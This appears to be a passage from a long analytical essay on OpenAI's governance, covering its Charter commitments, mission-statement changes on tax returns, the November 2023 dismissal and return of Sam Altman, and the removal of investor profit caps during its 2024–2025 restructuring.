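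OpenAI published new principles in April 2026, and Euronews (2026) compared them with the Charter and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That leaves room for a joint pause, but it does not commit OpenAI to giving up the lead or helping a rival finish. Altman also promised to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change," but he did not mention the 2018 promise. OpenAI has not withdrawn that promise, since the Charter was still on its website in June 2026 and the attorney general conditions require the PBC to publish it.

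Altman may have come to think that helping one project win is dangerous. Euronews quotes a blog post from the same month in which he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued for sharing the technology broadly so that no one has the ring. That would be a serious argument against the 2018 promise, but he did not make it in *Our principles*. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, and proposed shared safety standards. Such standards would let every company keep competing under common rules, whereas the Charter required OpenAI to stop competing in some circumstances.

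### Donors, recruits, investors and legislators

Donors gave the nonprofit $130.5 million, according to the open letter. The certificate gave them reason to expect that their money would stay in charitable use, and the IRS had confirmed in 2016 that gifts were deductible. They had less reason to expect a say in how OpenAI organized itself, because the bylaws normally gave the nonprofit "complete control and discretion" over the use of contributions.

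Early recruits may have relied on a promise that OpenAI would remain a pure nonprofit, which was in none of the three documents. Farrow and Marantz report that Altman made recruits this promise, and that programmers took significant pay cuts to work at OpenAI. The certificate did not forbid a for-profit subsidiary.

People who joined after 2019 knew about the subsidiary, but many still cared who controlled it. A group of former employees told the court in Musk's case that the nonprofit's control had been "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent." OpenAI's lawyers quoted that line approvingly in their May 2025 letter as evidence that the 2019 structure had served the mission, so OpenAI can hardly dispute it.

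OpenAI asked investors to accept the mission's priority, so the notice mainly warned them that profits came second. They could not complain later that they hadn't been told, but they could bargain for different terms in later rounds. According to the same letter, many potential investors stayed away from those rounds, and others invested on condition that OpenAI change its structure soon.

OpenAI also cited these commitments to the public and to lawmakers. In February 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the Charter's promise to assist others and the cap on returns as ways to align OpenAI's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI said the cap gave it less reason to pursue unlimited value and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

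Three months later Altman gave written testimony to a Senate subcommittee that was considering rules for AI. As the open letter quotes him, he told senators that OpenAI's "unusual structure" ensured that it "remains focused on [its] long-term mission." He listed five features:

- The principal entity was a nonprofit and public charity.
- The for-profit was subject to profit caps, under a subsidiary that the nonprofit fully controlled.
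- Each director had to act in furtherance of the mission, which he gave as "safe AGI that is broadly beneficial," and the nonprofit's main beneficiary was humanity, not investors.
- A majority of the board was independent, and independent directors held no equity.
- "Binding legal commitments" capped the profits of investors and employees, and the nonprofit kept everything left over.

In *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*, Altman wrote that Microsoft had no board seat and did not control OpenAI, and that "AGI technologies are explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern." According to the open letter, OpenAI's contract gave Microsoft no right to AGI technologies, which supports his statement about AGI.

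Most of Altman's description of the May 2023 arrangements was fair. The phrase "binding legal commitments" was also accurate, but it could easily mislead, because the caps bound investors under contracts that OpenAI and those investors could renegotiate, and senators were not parties to them. Altman's list gave no figures and did not mention that Microsoft's newest cap was due to rise every year. Senators deciding how strictly to regulate OpenAI might reasonably have treated the structure as a substitute for some of the rules they could have written. But they could not hold OpenAI to it, and the caps were gone within two and a half years.

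### A guarantee of the structure, or only of the purpose?

Ten former OpenAI employees signed the open letter, along with legal scholars such as Lawrence Lessig and economists including Oliver Hart, Joseph Stiglitz and Zingales. They wrote while OpenAI was still proposing to end the nonprofit's control, and they argued that this control was more than a convenient way to organize the business.

Their argument starts from the amended certificate, which states that OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. Building AGI is only one way of pursuing that purpose. Brockman had made the same distinction in a 2019 podcast, saying that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." A stronger competitive position is therefore not enough to justify a restructuring, because OpenAI could build AGI first without ensuring that it benefits humanity.

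The letter then cites *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case in which the court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets." An action that clearly threatens those goals is outside the corporation's legal powers, even if directors with no personal interest in the action approve it. The signatories thought that giving up control of a leading AI company was such an action, and that no price could make up for it. They compared it to a nuclear-safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

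They also argued that OpenAI had deliberately bound itself. It had foreseen in 2019 that investors would press for changes, and had committed itself to the mission "regardless of how the world evolves." In their view, OpenAI should not be able to discard the structure under the kind of pressure the structure was meant to resist.

In their letter of May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers answered the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), which argued that all the nonprofit's assets were dedicated to charitable purposes and that OpenAI had failed to protect them. By then OpenAI had decided to keep nonprofit control, and Taylor and Altman, announcing the decision, said the mission "remains the same." The lawyers called the mission OpenAI's "North Star" and said its structure had evolved for nearly a decade to serve it. Even if every asset was in a charitable trust,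 they wrote, the main assets were the nonprofit's financial stakes in the for-profit, and nobody had diverted those to private use. They added that, according to an independent valuation, the nonprofit had received fair value for what it transferred in 2019. They pointed to Mozilla, the charity behind the Firefox browser, as another nonprofit that pursues its mission through a for-profit subsidiary.

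The 2019 announcement supports OpenAI's reading better than the open letter suggests. The letter quotes OpenAI's pledge to put the mission ahead of returns and its commitment "regardless of how the world evolves," but the ellipsis between them omits the sentence in which OpenAI reserved the right to update its implementation. Readers of the full paragraph had fair warning that the structure could change, even though the commitment to the mission was unconditional.

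The letter also lists six safeguards that it wanted the attorneys general to preserve. They did not all rest on equally strong texts.

| Safeguard | Main text behind it |
|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Certificate and operating agreement |
| Leaders owe an enforceable duty to the purpose | Certificate and charity law |
| Investors' returns have caps | Contracts with investors |
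| Most directors are independent | OpenAI's public statements, including the Senate testimony |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Contract with Microsoft and the Senate testimony |
| OpenAI will stop competing and assist | Charter |

Only the first two come from the certificate, and OpenAI could change the other four without amending it. On the caps, the lawyers have the stronger argument if the nonprofit received fair value for what it gave up.

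The question of control is harder. The certificate did not require the nonprofit to control a for-profit, since none existed in 2015. But the purpose is to bring about a particular result, and a charity that no longer directs the work has far less power to do that. The lawyers' list of the nonprofit's main assets included its financial stakes but not control. If control is an asset, or a necessary means to the purpose, directors cannot treat it as a detail of implementation. The open letter's case is stronger on this point, although no court had to decide the question because OpenAI changed its plan.

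The answer also depends on how the mission is defined, and the lawyers were inconsistent. Early in their letter they described it as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but later they wrote that the nonprofit and the PBC would share the mission "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity." If the mission is to develop AGI, raising more money to stay ahead nearly always serves it, and stepping aside for a safer rival would mean abandoning it. If the mission is to "ensure" that AGI benefits humanity, as the certificate puts it, stepping aside could be the best way to fulfill it. The certificate's wording should prevail, because Delaware courts generally follow a certificate's plain meaning and consider outside statements only if the text is ambiguous.

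The October 2025 settlement made OpenAI's commitment to its mission more durable but limited the matters on which the mission comes first. That November, Not for Private Gain reported that the attorneys general had required OpenAI to write the mission into the PBC's own certificate. Under the California Department of Justice's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Not for Private Gain's *Update* (2026) calls this the most important of 20 concessions. On other matters, the directors balance the mission against shareholders' interests, whereas the operating agreement had put the mission first in everything.

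### The mission on the tax forms

American charities file a yearly tax return that includes a short description of their mission. In *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared the OpenAI nonprofit's returns for 2016 through 2024.

| Tax year | Main wording or change |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit "humanity as a whole," without needing a financial return; help the world build safe AI; share plans openly |
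| 2018 | Drops the sentence about working in a larger community and sharing plans openly |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity; develop and responsibly deploy safe AI itself |
| 2022 | Adds "safely," so that the AI "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, with no mention of safety or financial return |

The word "safely" was therefore in the description for only two years, but some reference to safe AI had been there from the start. Gioino (2026) brought the deletion of "safely" to a wider audience that February in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. The "6" in the headline may refer to the six wordings that result from the five changes Willison describes. In The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, a scholar of nonprofit accountability called the deletion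 a significant shift that had gone largely unreported.

OpenAI's removal of "safely" changed the mission summary on its tax form, not its legal purpose. The 2024 summary closely matches the phrase that the open letter quotes from the certificate as amended in April 2020, which does not include "safely." The one-sentence mission in the 2018 Charter also omitted the word, although the next sentence referred to "safe and beneficial AGI." OpenAI seems to have replaced an outdated description with its official one. The old text was also outdated in another respect. In 2023 it still described OpenAI as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return," although Microsoft had by then committed $13 billion to the for-profit.

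The mission description on the nonprofit's tax return still has some legal weight. Willison notes that the tax authorities can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission, so a broader statement gives them less to check. OpenAI could also have adopted the official wording and kept a sentence about safety. But its safety obligations no longer depend much on the return. In a statement published by Delaware News (2025), the state attorney general said OpenAI had committed to governance that "requires primacy for safety and security," and the mission-only rule for the PBC's directors applies whatever the nonprofit writes on its return.

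The tax forms were also a poor guide to the change that did matter legally, because the certificate's 2020 wording did not appear in them until the return for 2024.

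## Did the nonprofit board's control hold when it was used in November 2023?

In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors used their most direct power over the business by dismissing its chief executive, Sam Altman. They voted 4–0, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). Within five days they agreed to take him back, and three of the four gave up their seats.

Much of what outsiders know about the events of November 2023 comes from sworn testimony in the lawsuit that Musk lost in May 2026. Few of the witnesses were neutral. Altman and Microsoft were defendants, and the former directors were explaining a decision that had led to most of them losing their seats. Sutskever had helped to remove Altman but still held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

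### How the directors reached their decision

The board had six members. Altman, Brockman (who chaired it) and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, from a Georgetown University research center on security and technology.

Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had been waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). That happened after several directors left in quick succession. Sutskever and the three independent directors then made up a majority of the six-person board, so the board could act against its chief executive partly because of who happened to have resigned.

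Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns. She already thought the board was poorly informed. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that she was not surprised to learn of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. When McCauley joined the board in 2018, she believed that the structure could resist pressure from investors, but it depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed. Piedmont Exedra reports her testimony that the directors came to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She also described growing doubts about whether the board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit, just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

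If McCauley was right, the board's control had weakened well before it dismissed Sam Altman. Directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't judge a product launch or a contract on its merits, and replacing the chief executive may be the only useful power they have left.

The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying." He used a disappearing email and left Altman out because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, he "would just find a way to make them disappear." Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not check her accounts with the others involved, and when OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he said "it didn't occur to me." One section concerned an internal safety review of a model called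 GPT-4 Turbo, and Sutskever admitted that he had not really known whether Altman supported or opposed the review.

The memo was secondhand, but Murati did hold the views Sutskever passed on. In recorded testimony, she said Altman told one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite," according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The directors also had their own grievances, including Altman's undisclosed ownership of the startup fund. Another grievance concerned an October 2023 paper by Toner that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. Altman told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner should resign over the paper, but that director denied suggesting it, according to Field and Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

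Toner acknowledged that the board had not let Altman or Brockman give their side and had not looked at their personnel files. It had not consulted Microsoft, other investors or customers either.

### From dismissal to return

Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that the four directors signed a document on Thursday, November 16, that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. On Friday they told Altman and published a statement saying that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's ability to do its job (OpenAI, 2023). The statement gave no examples.

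Altman testified that the directors would not tell him any more than that. He warned them that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026). The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay in his job. He resigned that day, and three more people followed, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

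Microsoft at first seemed to accept the change, saying it remained "committed to Mira and their team" (O'Brien, 2023). By Saturday, however, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers preparing a new company to take in people leaving OpenAI, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Nadella said he did not want the people leaving to start a separate company or go to other recruiters.

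That weekend the directors also considered a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first. He was "very unhappy" about the idea and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter. Toner called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options." The talks were very brief. According to Sutskever, Anthropic raised practical obstacles, but he did not know what they were. OpenAI had said in 2019 that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization, but a leadership crisis prompted these talks, and no one had suggested that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

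By Sunday the two sides were negotiating Altman's return. Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to some arrangement, and that he and Nadella had rejected it. That night the directors said they stood firmly by their decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Even Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

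On Monday employees sent the board a letter threatening to quit and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft. More than 750 of the roughly 770 staff eventually signed it. Murati signed first. Sutskever, who had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way" about the dismissal, signed too.

On Tuesday, November 21, the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Of the directors who had dismissed them, only D'Angelo stayed.

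| Date | Directors |
|---|---|
| Before November 17, 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| After Altman's return | Bret Taylor (chair), Larry Summers, D'Angelo |
| From March 2024 | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo, Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo |

Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* includes Altman's message to staff and one from the new chairman, Bret Taylor. Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

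### Legal power and practical power

The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned its decision. Choosing and evaluating a chief executive are among a nonprofit board's main duties. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, told the jury that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft had no seat on the board.

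Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* repeats a report that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Toner, a director, she had violated her duties by voting for the dismissal. But the directors owed their duties to the nonprofit and its mission, as the 2018 term sheet stated, so harm to investors or employees did not by itself make the vote improper.

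Even the reversal followed legal procedure. Taylor testified that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one. The directors gave in because three other groups or events could ruin the company they controlled.

The first was the staff. The nonprofit controlled a business whose value lay largely in its researchers, and the board could not make them stay. Nearly all the staff had threatened to leave at once, and Murati testified that OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart."

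Microsoft then offered to hire OpenAI's employees, which would have let them leave together. It already supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a license to its technology, so those who moved could have continued similar work. Toner testified that the offer made the threat to leave more credible, gave Altman more leverage and "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission. Nadella said he made the offer because employees were already planning to leave en masse. Both accounts can be true, since Microsoft may have been responding to a threat that its offer then made much stronger.

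Employees also had money at stake, because a sale of their shares was pending. Outside buyers were very unlikely to pay a price based on the reported valuation of $80–90 billion if the company's researchers had left, so employees who hoped to sell had a reason to want the crisis over. It is hard to tell how much this mattered, because loyalty to Altman or anger at the board would also have led employees to sign. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity.

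The directors could have refused to resign. As Sutskever remembers it, when executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with the mission, Toner replied that it would be consistent. There is a serious argument for this view. If a company has become dangerous or its leaders can't be trusted, a charity for humanity's benefit might do better to let it fail. But failure would probably have sent the researchers to Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no authority over them. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but thought the answer in November 2023 was "definitely" no. He supported Altman's return, which he called "a Hail Mary," because he feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI.

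Microsoft also influenced who joined the nonprofit's new board. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Nadella acknowledged discussing 14 possible directors with his colleagues, that they vetoed at least two, and that one of the 14 later joined. Nadella described this as making suggestions, and said he had proposed mostly general business leaders because "I didn't think the challenge was safety." OpenAI's largest investor helped choose the people who were supposed to put the mission ahead of investors. Altman had also set conditions for his return. California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* reports that Musk's lawyer pressed him on these, which included the removal of the old board and Nadella's approval of the new one.

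### What the outside review found

The new board set up a committee of Taylor and Summers, which hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings but not the full report.

WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal." It found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and that the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons. The directors had believed that the dismissal would ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. They had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Taylor added that they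 had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

After receiving the findings, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman and returned Altman to his board seat. It also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

The committee was in an awkward position because Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board under the settlement that brought Altman back, were now reviewing whether that settlement had been right. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. Shivon Zilis, a former director and the mother of several of Musk's children, testified that the public never learned from the firm what had really happened. Her ties to Musk are a reason to treat her testimony with caution, but outsiders cannot check the summary against the evidence without the full report.

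WilmerHale found that the board's decision to remove Altman did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Yet Luciano-Adams reports that board members cited concerns about safety protocols among their reasons, and Field lists Altman's statements about safety processes among the alleged lies and omissions. These accounts are compatible if the directors doubted that Altman had told the truth about safety reviews but did not think a product was dangerous. Still, a board with a safety mission can't easily separate honesty about safety reviews from safety itself. Schizer, who was asked to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and misled others about it, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

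### Hollow control, or a badly managed dismissal?

On one reading, the episode showed that the nonprofit's control was hollow. The directors used a power that was clearly theirs, and people with no formal say forced them to reverse their decision and leave. Zilis said that Nadella's description of Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them" amounted to complete control, and called it "terrifying." Nadella testified that he had meant OpenAI's computing, its software interface and products such as Microsoft's Copilot, and was trying to reassure customers. Obsolete doubted that a later board would "ever again meaningfully stand up to the CEO or the for-profit entity."

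The other reading blames the directors for preparing poorly and failing to explain themselves. Sutskever thought they had rushed because they were inexperienced "in board matters," and that they had received poor legal advice. Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city" and said he never got a clear account of what Altman had done. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, but she said the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted." The employees also complained about the process in their letter.

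Murati's conduct is the best evidence that preparation might have changed the outcome. Toner testified that Murati's concerns were a significant factor in the decision, but that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her staff so. Murati wanted the board to legitimize the dismissal before she would serve as interim chief executive, while Toner thought Murati had to help legitimize it: "she didn't realize that she was the wind." The directors should have settled this before November 16. If they had had a successor ready to explain the decision and examples they could share, they might have kept enough of the staff to hold out. Instead, two of the main sources for their case signed the letter against them within three days.

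But even if the board had prepared better, employees could still have left and Microsoft could still have hired them. At most, better preparation might have persuaded both not to. The board's control therefore depended on the consent of people it was supposed to be able to overrule. This part of the first reading holds even if the directors' mistakes decided the outcome.

Some evidence that could decide between the two readings may already exist. Employees' messages from that weekend might show whether people signed because they had no explanation, because they trusted Altman or because they feared the share sale would fall through. If most mainly wanted reasons, the directors' silence was probably decisive. Microsoft's internal messages could show whether Nadella would have kept backing Murati if the board had given him a documented account on Friday. Microsoft's first statement suggests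 that he might have, but his lawyers were working on the alternative within a day.

A second confrontation would be a better test of the board's control, especially over a decision that cost investors and employees a great deal of money. In 2023 the board was not trying to stop a profitable product, so even a successful dismissal would have revealed little about whether it could stop one. A board might investigate properly, hear management's side, secure a successor and publish its reasons before halting such a product. If it still had to back down because the staff and the largest investor rejected the decision, poor preparation could not explain the failure.

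## How were the caps removed, and what did the nonprofit get in return?

In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion and reportedly promised investors that it would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) within two years or repay the money with 9 percent interest, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* The investors' leverage was contractual, unlike that of the employees who made the board reinstate Altman in November 2023 by threatening to leave.

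### Money with a deadline

The investors bought convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares if the borrower meets agreed conditions. heise online's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co* explains that the notes would become a little more than 4 percent of OpenAI's shares. If OpenAI missed the deadline for meeting the conditions, investors could ask for their money back or try to negotiate a larger block of shares. Before the round closed, BTW Media, drawing on Reuters, reported that a valuation of $150 billion depended on taking control away from the nonprofit's board and removing the caps on returns.

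OpenAI could hardly have repaid the notes from its earnings. If the 9 percent was an annual rate, it would have owed about $7.8 billion after two years. In 2024 it had revenue of $3.7 billion and a net loss of more than $5 billion, according to the leaked accounts that Quartz (2026) described.

The next funding round was larger and gave OpenAI less time to restructure. On March 31, 2025, the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion and planned to pass $10 billion of that on to co-investors, according to its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* reports that the round required OpenAI to finish restructuring by the end of 2025. SoftBank paid $7.5 billion of its own share in April and held the remaining $22.5 billion for a second payment.

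Obsolete put the amount that investors in the two rounds could claw back at $26.6 billion, which is probably the $6.6 billion in notes plus $20 billion from the SoftBank round. SoftBank itself had paid only $7.5 billion by May, so much of the total was probably money that investors could withhold rather than reclaim.

The nonprofit's board controlled the company that accepted these terms. Afterward, any director who wanted to keep the caps had to weigh the loss of billions of dollars. OpenAI later argued that it had to restructure to keep its funding. It was right, but partly because of promises it had made to get that funding. Its defense is that it had little choice, because many investors had turned it down. Outsiders can't tell how many of those investors would have accepted a cap in return for a lower price.

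Microsoft already had capped rights to a large share of future profits and could veto any change to them, according to Holmes, Drew and Koehn in *Why Microsoft Will Likely Keep Its Iron Grip on OpenAI’s Future Profits*. Some other investors hoped Microsoft would give up those rights, because they lowered the value of newer shares. Newer investors therefore objected to both the limit on their own returns and the size of Microsoft's claim. Giving everyone ordinary shares could meet both objections, but only if Microsoft agreed to a percentage stake.

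### The December 2024 plan and its price

News broke in September 2024 that Altman planned to end the nonprofit board's control and take billions of dollars in equity, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI (2024) published its plan on December 27. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, and the nonprofit would swap its interest for PBC shares "at a fair valuation determined by independent financial advisors."

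OpenAI explained that in 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI, but major companies were now investing hundreds of billions in AI. At that scale, it wrote, investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness." It also objected that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission." OpenAI had designed that restriction itself, as a protection. Under the 2018 term sheet, directors owed their duties only to the nonprofit.

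The announcement described the caps as part of the 2019 structure but did not say that OpenAI would remove them. Readers had to infer this from the phrase "ordinary shares of stock." Hays (2024), in *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company*, inferred the same day that any limit on investors' returns was likely to change.

Former employees, nonprofits and legal scholars opposed the plan, mostly because it would end the nonprofit's control. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags." He worried that a well-funded nonprofit would give the PBC too much room to turn into a "normal company." OpenAI might see less need to serve the mission in its own products, for example in their pricing or safety, if it could point to a rich charity.

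The other dispute was about how much the nonprofit should receive. A charity may give up property only for fair value, and nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly what the nonprofit owned. Valuation experts could not tell Transformer whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. Chan Loui inferred from its tax filings that it held at most half of the rights to future profits, which would be worth no more than $78.5 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $157 billion.

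Experts also disagreed about whether the nonprofit should be paid for losing control. Karen Blackistone, general counsel of an investment firm, saw no legal obligation to pay for control separately from the nonprofit's share of the company's value. Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, thought the nonprofit had to be compensated for everything of value it lost, including control. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who had advised another AI company on its fundraising, said that removing the charity's control would make OpenAI considerably more valuable to investors. If so, giving up control without payment would have transferred that added value to the other shareholders.

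### Musk's bid

In February 2025 Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, more than three times the $30 billion stake OpenAI was reportedly considering giving it. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers called the bid a pretext for disrupting the company's fundraising and restructuring. The letter cites an Axios report that supports this view, in which Musk's lawyers said he would drop the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan.

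The bid made the December plan harder to carry out, even if it was insincere. The nonprofit's directors would have had to explain why they were accepting so much less for the same assets, and the groups that petitioned California's attorney general cited the bid when they asked for a proper valuation. The lawyers answered that the bid was irrelevant because the recapitalization involved no change of control. That was a good answer in May, when OpenAI had decided to keep nonprofit control, but in February OpenAI was still proposing to end it.

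The price implied by the bid, as a share of OpenAI's value, depends on which valuation is used. The bid was about 62 percent of the $157 billion valuation from the last completed funding round, but only 29 percent of the $340 billion valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly raising money. The 29 percent figure is close to the 26 percent stake that the nonprofit received that October while keeping control.

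Musk may also have helped preserve that control. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that in February OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit as a defense against a hostile takeover. A charity's power to appoint a company's directors protects management from an unwelcome buyer even if the charity doesn't use that power to protect the public.

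### May 2025: control stays, caps go

On May 5, 2025, after talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, OpenAI dropped its December plan to end the nonprofit's control and said the nonprofit would keep control of the PBC. It also openly announced the other part of the plan, which was to remove the caps on returns. In a letter to employees that OpenAI published, Altman wrote that the company was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock," which he called "not a sale, but a change of structure to something simpler."

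OpenAI argued that the new plan would still meet its commitment to investors such as SoftBank and Thrive Capital, according to The Information. One investor called it the "best outcome given the parameters that exist right now." Without caps, OpenAI could also consider a stock market listing again, which its private investors generally wanted.

In 2024 investors had reportedly tied OpenAI's valuation to ending both nonprofit control and the caps, but in 2025 they accepted the removal of the caps alone. They may have cared more about returns than control, or decided after November 2023 that the nonprofit's control no longer threatened them. Axios considered another dismissal of Altman extremely unlikely because the board was "now much more tightly under his control."

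The attorneys general could also go to court to protect the nonprofit's control if they thought the nonprofit needed it to carry out its purpose. Whether the caps lasted depended mainly on the directors, because the nonprofit could exchange its right to profits above the caps for fair value.

### OpenAI's reasons and the replies

Altman's main argument was that the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did "in a world of many great AGI companies." If several companies build AGI, competition should push down prices and leave each with less profit, so there may be no vast surplus for a nonprofit to collect.

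But Obsolete pointed out that the caps cost investors nothing if OpenAI never earns enough to reach them, so investors would have no reason to want them gone. If a company fights to remove its caps, its investors probably see a real chance of reaching them.

The caps still mattered, although competition may have made the most extreme profits less likely. OpenAI's reported value of $300 billion was already higher than the roughly $250 billion that others had to receive before the nonprofit's main claim began.

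OpenAI's argument about simplicity was better. Fortune (2025) quotes Altman as saying that a PBC would be "a more understandable structure" and that more capital would make mergers and acquisitions easier. Companies often pay for acquisitions with their own shares, and a seller can value an ordinary share more easily than a capped claim whose worth depends on other investors' secret contracts. Employees comparing job offers face the same difficulty. In the May letter, OpenAI's lawyers listed competitors' planned spending for that year, including up to $65 billion at Meta and $75 billion at Google. They warned that if OpenAI fell behind, a few companies with no charitable purpose might end up with AGI.

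Zingales argued that a cap of 100 times the investment did not really limit OpenAI's ability to raise money. This is convincing for the first round but less so for later ones, because Microsoft's 2023 investment had a cap of only 6x. At 6x, an investor who bought in at a valuation of $300 billion would reach the limit at about $1.8 trillion, ignoring dilution. Somebody investing tens of billions of dollars could reasonably object to that. But OpenAI could have simplified its structure without making returns unlimited, for example by giving everyone the same kind of share with one published cap. Its complaints about complexity are a better reason for a change like that than for removing the limit.

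OpenAI also promised the nonprofit more money sooner. The May letter referred to "more immediate access to capital," and at the closing the board's chairman promised "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). This was a serious advantage, because under the old terms the nonprofit's main payment came last, perhaps decades away, when most decisions about AGI might already have been made. The nonprofit could use its shares to fund work on AI's risks while that work could still help.

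Some critics thought the reversal on control did not go far enough. Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told Axios that by leaving the nonprofit in control, OpenAI was keeping a status quo that "has failed to uphold the enterprise's nonprofit mission."

### The closing

OpenAI still needed Microsoft's agreement and had to satisfy the attorneys general. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives privately said the company might leave California if it did not get its way. Altman later wrote that he had told the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued. Both attorneys general decided not to oppose the transaction after OpenAI accepted their governance conditions.

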